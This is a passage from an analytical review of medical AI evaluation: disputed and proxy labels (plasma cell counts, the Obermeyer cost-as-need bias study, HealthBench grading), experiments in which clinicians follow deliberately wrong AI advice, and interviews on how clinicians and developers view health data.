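Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, applies the argument to software that counts plasma cells, a type of white blood cell, in images of bone marrow. A diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a cancer of these cells, requires them to make up at least 10% of the marrow. Plasma cells range from normal to highly abnormal in appearance, and experienced haematologists classify borderline cells differently. Suppose two haematologists examine the same 500 cells and disagree about only eight. If one counts 46 plasma cells (9.2%) and the other counts 54 (10.8%), only the second finds enough for the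 diagnosis.

A majority vote would turn each of those eight cells into a definite yes or no. Gitau prefers soft labels, which keep the split. If three of five experts call a cell a plasma cell, its label is 0.6. Developers could also publish kappa with every dataset and let the model leave unclear cells unclassified. These proposals are sensible, but a soft label records how experts voted, so if all five make the same mistake, the wrong answer gets a label of 1.0.

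Gitau presents no new measurements of disagreement, and one conclusion goes too far. Gitau argues that an output is correct when it coheres with a professional standard, itself open to revision, rather than when it corresponds to a reality independent of anyone's mind. That may be true of the line between two kinds of cell, but whether a patient's bones weaken over the next year doesn't depend on where haematologists draw that line.

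### Cost as a proxy for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a label that nobody disputed, the cost of a patient's care. It examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. Health systems used this figure as a measure of need. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

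The researchers compared the 2013–2015 scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with the patients' health in the year the software was predicting. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

The software predicted costs almost equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A developer who tested the software against cost, its own label, would have found almost nothing wrong. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients received less care because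 of poverty, distrust and discrimination.

According to the abstract, removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which is unavailable to any model in advance, so a hospital should not expect better software to achieve the same result.

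They also trained new models on the same hospital's data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

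According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target combining cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives the reduction as 84%.

Doctors' discretion did little to correct the fault. They received information from each patient's record along with the score, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled in the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have produced 26.9%. The enrolment figures don't show why doctors made so little difference. Doctors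 may have trusted the score, but administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it is based on recorded diagnoses. People who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed, so the true gap in health may be larger than the study found. And a hospital with limited places wants to enrol the patients the programme would help most, who aren't necessarily the sickest.

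### Five tools at one hospital

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed the radiology department of a large American hospital for 11 months in 2019 as it decided whether to adopt five AI tools. They sat in on 31 meetings and interviewed managers, most of whom were also practising radiologists. The managers chose the tools largely for their high reported accuracy, then tried them on the hospital's own images and were disappointed by all five.

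| Tool | Reported score | Developers' label | Hospital's label in the trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Experts' drawings | One neuroradiologist | Moved forward |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Moved forward |
| Chest X-ray sorting | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Two radiologists' consensus | Moved forward |
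| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy | Mostly one radiologist | In doubt |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist | In doubt |

The scores are AUCs, except for the brain tool, whose developers used a similar measure of overlap. That tool made at least one mistake that nobody could blame on the label. One manager said its outline "takes half the scalp with it."

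The bone age tool's results were harder to interpret. When it disagreed with the hospital's radiologists, managers wondered whether its developers had followed different standards, and then how consistent their own radiologists were. Nobody could settle the disagreement, because no further test can establish a child's true bone age.

The managers also found that radiologists in the mammogram tool's development had not looked at the patients' earlier images, because the developers wanted a fair comparison with software that used only the current one. In practice, radiologists regard skipping the earlier images as malpractice. The tool's reported lead of 0.11 may therefore have been over radiologists working without information they would normally use.

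Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that labels capture experts' answers but not the skilled practice behind them. For the two breast tools, though, the hospital's labels were weaker than the developers'. The developers had relied largely on biopsies and follow-up, whereas the hospital judged most cases by one radiologist's opinion because better evidence was expensive and slow to collect. One manager noted that it takes at least a year to learn whether a negative result was wrong. The trials of these tools could show that the software and the radiologist disagreed, but usually not which was right.

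Poor labels did not always lead the managers to reject a tool. They went ahead with the brain tool partly because they thought their existing way of measuring tumours was terrible. They accepted some errors from the chest tool because it only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays. Only one department made these decisions, and the tools were from 2019, but the decisions show that people can start by taking labels at face value and change their minds once they examine how the labels were made.

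### Benchmarks that clinicians grade

Free-text answers are harder to grade than yes-or-no answers, and developers of language models often ask clinicians to grade them. In OpenAI's HealthBench, models answer health questions and clinicians write the criteria for a good answer. Another model, GPT-4.1, then decides whether each answer meets those criteria. To check this grader, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with clinicians' decisions and concluded that it reached "clinician-level agreement".

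Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, re-analysed the 5,105 examples in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had graded an answer for factual accuracy.

| | Both clinicians yes | Clinicians split | Both clinicians no |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 yes | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1 no | 221 | 208 | 205 |

These counts imply that GPT-4.1 matched a given clinician 78.5% of the time, while the two clinicians matched each other 75.4% of the time. But a program that always answered "yes" would have matched a clinician 78.8% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.24 between GPT-4.1 and a clinician and 0.26 between clinicians. GPT-4.1 agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with each other, but neither level of agreement is high.

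Kaul and Khurshid then ask how accurate each grader could be. They assume that the graders were right on the 3,380 examples (66.2%) where all three agreed. On the rest, the correct answers could all be the opposite of GPT-4.1's or all the same as GPT-4.1's. The middle row below shows a less extreme possibility, calculated from the same counts.

| Assumed truth where the three did not all agree | GPT-4.1 accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy |
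|---|---|---|
| Always the opposite of GPT-4.1's answer | 66.2% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4.1 right in half the splits, wrong when both clinicians contradict it | 78.5% | 87.7% |
| Always GPT-4.1's answer | 100% | 78.5% |

Kaul and Khurshid report 87.6% for the clinicians in the first case. That figure could not be higher, whichever answers are taken as correct, because the clinicians disagreed on 1,258 examples and one of them must have been wrong each time. GPT-4.1's range would be even wider without the assumption that unanimous answers are correct, since all three graders can make the same mistake.

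The calculation shows what is possible without estimating how likely it is, and the extreme cases are unlikely. It still poses a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a benchmark to show that a model is more accurate than clinicians.

Clinicians may also grade more conventionally than they practise. Kaul and Khurshid examined the criteria on clinical facts or decisions in a later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, and traced about 86% of them to a passage in a guideline or similar document. They contrast this with studies in which doctors followed guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. But the two percentages measure different things, and doctors sometimes depart from guidelines because they don't know them.

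A document can also replace an observed outcome. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a test question from a published case in which the drug ivacaftor had ended a woman's pancreatitis. They had Google's Gemini check the answer against the drug's official product information, as the developers of one benchmark had done. Gemini accepted "ineffective" as correct, because the official text covers only approved uses. When they attached the case report, it selected "effective, with low certainty". One recovery is weak evidence that a drug works, but it is better evidence than the lack of any mention in a document that was never meant to cover such cases.

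They also reviewed 789 evaluations of language models that dealt at least nominally with treatment. In 702 of these (88.9%), researchers had judged the answers by guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 were reusable tests of treatment based on what happened to real patients.

### Whether outcomes make better labels

Outcomes can mislead too, because doctors choose treatments based partly on how ill patients are. For example, a drug might cut deaths by a quarter, from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 4% to 3% in mild ones. If doctors give it to 800 of 1,000 severe patients and 200 of 1,000 mild ones, 246 of the 1,000 treated patients will die, compared with 112 of the 1,000 untreated. A model trained on these outcomes without data on severity would estimate that the drug more than doubles the risk of death.

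Treatment can also make a correct warning look false. If Maria's doctor admits her and a procedure prevents a heart attack, her label will be "no event".

Kaul and Khurshid would train models on long-term patient records but test them, where possible, on whether they can predict the results of randomized trials. Randomization solves the problem in the drug example because severity no longer determines who gets treated. They acknowledge that trials can be small, lose patients or exclude the kinds of people doctors usually see, and suggest that a model could learn how these features of a trial's design affect its result. That would require many trials of different designs. Trials also mainly measure average effects, so they can't provide a label for which treatment would have been better for Maria.

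Expert consensus is therefore sometimes the best standard available. It is the only standard for bone age, and Kaul and Khurshid accept that people should judge qualities such as empathy. Consensus can also be much better than a single opinion. If three experts are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time (0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15). But experts who read the same incomplete file will tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote adds little accuracy.

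A developer who can't apply a better standard to every patient can still apply one to a random sample. If researchers follow 400 patients for a year and find that the model was right about 340, its true accuracy is about 85%, give or take 3.5 percentage points, whatever it scored against the original label. The sample has to include patients who were healthy according to both the model and the label. Doctors wouldn't biopsy those patients, but they can ask them to come back in a year.

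## Experiments on clinicians who are given wrong advice

A doctor has to decide whether to act on a model's output long before a one-year follow-up can show that it was wrong about the patient. To find out how often doctors notice such errors in time, researchers deliberately give them wrong advice. In the standard design, clinicians judge a set of cases alone and then judge them again with AI advice, which the researchers have made correct for some cases and wrong for others. The drop in accuracy on the cases with wrong advice measures overreliance, provided those cases contain evidence that the advice is wrong.

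In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed ten skin lesions and gave a management plan for each. They then saw an AI's diagnosis and could keep or change their answers.

Many experiments leave out the unaided judgement and only compare correct advice with wrong advice. Let u be clinicians' accuracy alone, c their accuracy with correct advice and w their accuracy with wrong advice. Then

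c − w = (c − u) + (u − w).

The first bracket is the benefit of correct advice and the second is the harm of wrong advice. If correct advice helps at all, reporting only c − w overstates the harm.

### Wrong suggestions and experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on clinicians who are given wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. They were shown suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the product up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

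| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestion | Accuracy with wrong suggestion | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice and still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

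A smaller experiment included the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. These are small numbers, but they are compared with readings made without AI, so the falls measure the harm done by wrong advice.

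Trainees show a similar pattern. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on cancers, while the accuracy of residents who had finished a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. But even when the AI was correct, the early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of cancers, so some of their errors came from a lack of skill.

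The effect of experience suggests that readers may follow wrong advice simply because they can't tell it is wrong. A trainee who is unsure what a tumour looks like may defer to the software without having any view about the data behind it.

Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in the main set wrong, which hospitals would hardly tolerate in software they had bought. If a share e of the advice is wrong, accuracy with the AI is (1 − e)c + ew, and the AI improves on unaided reading when

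e < (c − u) / (c − w).

Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 70% alone (an invented figure). The AI would then help them if fewer than 16% of its suggestions were wrong. They would score about 62% at the experiment's error rate and about 77% at an error rate of 5%. So readers who follow wrong advice most of the time may still do better with the software than without it, if it is wrong rarely enough. This assumes that they would trust a more accurate AI only as much as the one in the experiment, but they would probably check it less often and miss a larger share of its errors.

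### Biased models and explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied the kind of error that a flawed dataset can produce. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read up to nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

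The clinicians judged two cases without AI. They then judged six with it, and for three of those the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

Clinicians diagnosed patients correctly 73.0% of the time without AI. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, clinicians also chose the correct treatment less often with a biased model (55.1% of the time) than without AI (70.3%).

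About half of the participants also saw an explanation in the form of an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. For biased models, the image often highlighted irrelevant areas, which could have warned the clinicians. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, an improvement of 2.3 points over biased predictions without explanations (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may therefore have had no effect or undone more than half of the damage, but they clearly did not remove all of it.

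Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. This suggests that a naive view of data may have caused the mistakes, but to show that, researchers would have to find that the third who did know about bias followed the biased models less often.

Later studies of explanations have had mixed results. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image influenced the model. The second increase was not statistically significant. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs lost somewhat more confidence when the predictions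 were wrong if they also saw explanations, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm the difference.

The format of a language model's explanation seems to affect how well doctors diagnose with its help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats in radiology. Physicians did best with step-by-step reasoning, whereas a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. This may be because doctors can check each step against the scan. A list gives them less to check, although it resembles how they normally write down their thinking.

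### Physicians who consult language models

The more recent trials let physicians decide whether to consult the AI. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, which they describe in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

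Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The 14 points are an average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other three, the loss on the faulty cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that roughly 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't consult it were unaffected, the loss on the faulty cases among those who did was about 40 points, close to the figure for Dratsch's most experienced radiologists. As in that experiment, the comparison group received correct advice rather than working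 alone. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial of a safeguard. The 72 physicians received six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of three other language models' judgements. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

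This result is useful, but the light may have helped only by telling physicians which advice to doubt. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had planted errors that other models could recognize. If an error came from a gap shared by all the models' training data, the other models might well agree with it, and the light would be green.

Some physicians were harder to mislead. In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study of skin disease diagnosis with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says that wrong AI explanations were much less persuasive to people with clinical training, though they still had some effect. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the researchers suggest that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI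 against it, while a layperson uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. But explanations from a language model also improved the physicians' accuracy less than any other type of explanation did.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found a similar trade-off. Lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians and made no difference to specialists. When the model's responses were biased, the less experienced physicians lost much of that benefit.

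### Outcomes that contradict the AI

In all of these experiments, doctors needed medical knowledge to detect the error, so a wrong answer might reflect ignorance rather than deference. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) avoided this problem by using an invented disease and treatment. Doctors recruited online each saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the treatment and 30 as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

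The classification had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the treatment. At the end, the doctors rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
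| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about ten fewer patients in the "less sensitive" group, and about five of those ten would have recovered because of the treatment. The ratings were nearly the same in both experiments, although the treatment worked well in one and did nothing in the other.

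The doctors had limited evidence against the classification. If a doctor treated 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, the recovery rates would differ by 14 points or more about a third of the time by chance alone. A doctor with some initial trust in the AI could therefore reasonably keep some of it. But these chance differences would favour each group equally often, so they can't explain an average gap of more than 18 points between the ratings. Doctors who acted on the classification also treated fewer of the "less sensitive" patients, so they gathered less evidence that could have corrected it.

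Vinas and colleagues asked the doctors in the first experiment how reliable they thought the AI's classification had been. They expected those who thought it reliable to follow it more closely, but found no significant relationship. General attitudes to AI didn't predict whom the doctors treated either. There is little direct evidence on whether opinions about a system affect reliance on it, and these findings are evidence against such an effect. They aren't strong evidence, because the doctors answered one question about reliability after the task, and people may not know what influenced them.

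### Good advice that clinicians ignore

Clinicians also make the opposite mistake of trusting advice too little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) on how professional radiologists combined AI predictions with their own information. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the overlap between the predictions and what they already knew, and traced the lack of improvement to these errors.

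An invented example shows how these errors interact. A patient has a 10% risk of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 4, and the AI's positive prediction also has a ratio of 4. If the two were independent, she could multiply them to get 16, which would raise the risk to 64%. But the AI's prediction depends largely on the same shadow, so the correct combined ratio might be only 5, for a risk of 36%. If she ignores the overlap but also discounts the AI's ratio to 2, she will arrive at 47%. The discount partly makes up for the double counting when she and the AI agree, but it keeps her too close to her own opinion when they disagree.

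Radiologists who discount the AI are evidently not treating it as a complete picture of the patient. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* also reports, from its own estimates, that people give AI advice more weight the more accurate they believe it to be. This finding fits better than the results of Vinas and colleagues with the idea that opinions about a system affect how much people rely on it, although a belief about accuracy need not come from a belief about data.

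Physicians have also gained little from good language models. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have rejected its good answers or not known how to ask for them. The trial also used an older model. A later trial, cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a modest improvement when physicians used GPT-4 while receiving information about the patient in stages.

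Making clinicians more suspicious doesn't always improve their decisions, because both errors occur. Suppose a doctor and a model give different yes-or-no answers in 100 cases, and the model is right in 70 of them. If she follows it 80% of the time regardless of the case, she gets 62 right. If a warning reduces this to 50%, she gets 50 right. A safeguard needs to help her tell good advice from bad, as the traffic light did.

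Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers depend too heavily on measures such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task, which often don't show when clinicians find the software useful.

### Whether beliefs about data are responsible

Wrong advice from people can have the same effect as wrong advice from software. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine advice as they judged chest X-rays. People had written all the advice, but the researchers told the participants that some of it came from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the participants significantly less accurate, whichever source they were told it came from.

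If a belief about datasets were the main cause of overreliance, the AI label would probably make a difference. It still could in other settings, since studies conflict on whether people prefer human or machine advice. But British breast screening offers a similar example without software. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that second readers agreed with the first reader more often when the first reader was the more experienced of the two. Vinas and colleagues had also found their pattern of results earlier among internet users, using a classification that they didn't explicitly attribute to an AI.

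The effort of checking advice is another possible cause. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which automation bias grew as advice became more complicated to verify. Time pressure may matter too. Qazi's physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case in the first trial.

The experiments also leave out the situation in which the belief should matter most, when a doctor could learn more by questioning the patient. They use written cases, where all the evidence is already on the page. Researchers could instead simulate consultations in which an actor playing Maria mentions the stairs only if the doctor asks, and count how many doctors ask after seeing a reassuring score.

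The most direct way to test whether the belief that datasets faithfully represent patients causes overreliance would be to tell some clinicians about gaps in a model's training data and see whether they followed its wrong advice less often. No such experiment appears to have been published, although a small one could have gone unnoticed, so the question seems to remain untested.

A few studies come close. Qazi and colleagues told physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, but not what it had been trained on, and combined this with the traffic light. The mammography pilot *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* varied the explanations that radiologists received and primed their attitudes to AI, but an attitude to AI in general isn't a belief about a particular dataset. Vinas and colleagues didn't tell their doctors how the classification system had been built or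 tested. They think the doctors probably assumed it had been validated, and that calling it experimental might have made the doctors take the patients' outcomes more seriously.

A proper test could randomly assign doctors to three groups that use the same model. One group would be told nothing about the training data, another only that it covered two million patients, and the third that most of the records didn't say whether chest pain came on with exertion. All three would see the same outputs, including correct ones, errors caused by that missing information, and errors with other causes. If the belief causes overreliance, doctors who know about the gap should reject more of the errors it caused and still accept the correct outputs. If they reject all outputs more often, the warning has only made them more suspicious of the model.

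Such a trial would have to be larger than most so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in how often doctors follow wrong advice, researchers would need about 385 independent decisions in each group. If each doctor judged three relevant cases, that would take nearly 130 doctors per group, or somewhat more because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. Qazi's first trial had 22 doctors per group.

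## Surveys and interviews on who holds the belief

In surveys and interviews, most of the clinicians and developers questioned readily listed faults in the data, although critics of clinical AI tend to assume that one group or the other believes datasets faithfully represent reality.

### Clinicians on their own records

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, published in October 2026, reports on a survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta between February and April 2025 and interviews with 11. Most worked in intensive care or emergency departments. One emergency physician said there was "a lot of garbage" among vital signs. A nurse complained that nobody could tell who had entered the original information, and an intensive care physician worried about patient groups on whom hospitals have little data.

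In the survey, 47% of respondents agreed that AI provides reliable insights, and 79% agreed that relying on it too much poses risks to patients. The paper attributes the distrust to concerns about data quality, but these survey questions were about AI, so the evidence for that link comes from a few interviewees. Three-quarters of respondents would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. If having more data increased trust, respondents should trust AI more in intensive care, where staff record far more data about each patient. However, clinicians may simply be more careful when a mistake could kill someone.

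Clinicians elsewhere doubted other parts of the belief. For *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* (2025), N'Diaye, Qiao and colleagues interviewed 16 people in South Carolina between August 2023 and April 2024: five people with HIV, five professionals who treat HIV patients, five data scientists and a health department worker. They also ran a focus group with three health officials. One clinician doubted the labels, pointing out that researchers often select patients by billing code, although doctors "do not always bill to match what's clinically significant". *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* describes a workshop in which a clinician admitted that symptoms go unrecorded when doctors lack the time to ask about them all.

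People in these studies made specific complaints that matched what audits have found, which suggests that they knew the faults from their own work. Some complaints were to be expected, though, because the studies invited people to talk about problems.

### Developers in Zurich and elsewhere

The most direct evidence that developers hold the belief comes from one hospital. For *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* (2023), Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues followed a team in Zurich from October 2020 to December 2021 as it designed software to predict delayed cerebral ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the brain that can follow a burst aneurysm. The researchers surveyed 95 clinicians, ran a focus group with three clinicians and three developers, and held 11 interviews.

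The developers tended to see data as the most reliable basis for a decision, because "the model chose the most relevant factors to make accurate predictions". The clinicians saw the predictions as "only one piece of the puzzle" and sought the remaining information from the patient.

The model could select only from the 60 factors it was given. After admission, its score changed only with laboratory and blood gas results. An attending physician gave the example of a patient who suddenly couldn't move an arm, whose score would stay the same until her blood results changed. A resident asked for a way to enter physical examination findings.

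The study included only four developers: a data scientist, a designer and two software engineers. A developer can also think that a model's predictors are the best available without thinking that they fully describe the patient. The clinicians, for their part, doubted any pattern that published research didn't already support, a reason for distrust unrelated to gaps in the data. One resident saw that a high white blood cell count had raised the score and wondered whether this was a random correlation. Such doubt could lead a doctor to reject a correct output.

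A later study led by the same researcher found almost the reverse. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, surveyed 19 health data scientists from several continents in three rounds and interviewed 25 physicians and 36 nurses who worked in intensive care. Of the data scientists, 47% thought AI should not be used in diagnostic decisions, and one cited unsolved problems with bias. The clinicians welcomed help with diagnosis as long as they kept the final say. They did not mention biased algorithms, but they worried that software would treat every patient in a standardized way.

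The two groups answered different questions, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers explicitly asked the data scientists to consider ethics, but asked the clinicians about future teamwork with AI and who should control it. The percentages are also hard to interpret, since the paper equates one data scientist with 9.1% of the panel, which implies a panel of 11. Still, the study shows that some prominent data scientists are warier of medical data than the Zurich team was.

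Other developers also know that doctors' decisions shape the data. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (Adibi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarizes discussions among machine learning researchers at a symposium in Vancouver in December 2024. One group noted that doctors usually order MRI scans only for patients they already suspect of having a disease, and called the collection of healthcare data inherently biased. Yet the introduction to the same session expresses hope for "comprehensive patient representations" that combine scans, notes, genes and signals from the body. People can evidently know that today's data are selective and still hope that combining enough kinds of data will represent patients fully.

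The same hope appears in Germany. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the social dimensions of AI integration in healthcare*, interviewed 38 people in Tübingen between August 2022 and March 2023: clinicians, students, lecturers, AI experts and institutional staff. All five groups raised data quality and security, but the study counted a group if one member mentioned the topic, and it put data errors in the same category as privacy. Interviewees who said what AI needed often asked for larger and more standardized datasets. These would help with rare diseases, but would not fill gaps that all the records share.

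Developers who work closely with specialists also seem to know where their labels come from. *(De)troubling transparency* reports interviews with a team building a model for pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs). A data scientist said the "ground truth" came from the hospital's own dataset, and a biomedical scientist added that groups of specialists had agreed on the diagnoses in meetings. The biomedical scientist thought consensus was better than one person's opinion and wanted to know how other hospitals had prepared their data.

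### Known gaps that nobody has to fix

If clinicians and many developers doubt the data, the belief may persist because of what their jobs require and reward. The interviews in South Carolina support this explanation. Clinicians there told N'Diaye and colleagues that health systems didn't reward them for recording social circumstances, because nobody can bill for it. One reported never entering a patient's ethnicity or gender. No particular employee was responsible for checking the quality of records, and a data scientist said that nobody was looking at whether they were complete. The data scientists warned researchers about the data's limits, but they handed over datasets with gaps that everyone who handled the data had expected someone else to deal with.

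*Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025) draws on 22 interviews with people who build machine learning systems, not specifically for medicine. They often wrote down assumptions informally and forgot some of them, and their way of working let unchecked assumptions persist. *Development and Validation of ML-DQA* (2022), which presents a method for checking health data, cites earlier interviews in which practitioners called work on data slow, hard to track and rushed. One interviewee said, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work."

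Priorities can have a similar effect. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* describes how the team behind one model first asked whether their organization's data could produce good enough predictions. Explaining those predictions became a goal only after clinicians had commented.

*Balancing between A and I*, a commentary on cancer research, describes a study that predicted how long patients would survive after their first tumour, using information about any second or third tumour. Patients have to live long enough to develop a second tumour, so the model was using information that wasn't available at the time of the first, which made it look more accurate than it was. A team can make this mistake simply by using every column in the table, even if it has no opinion about whether data are faithful.

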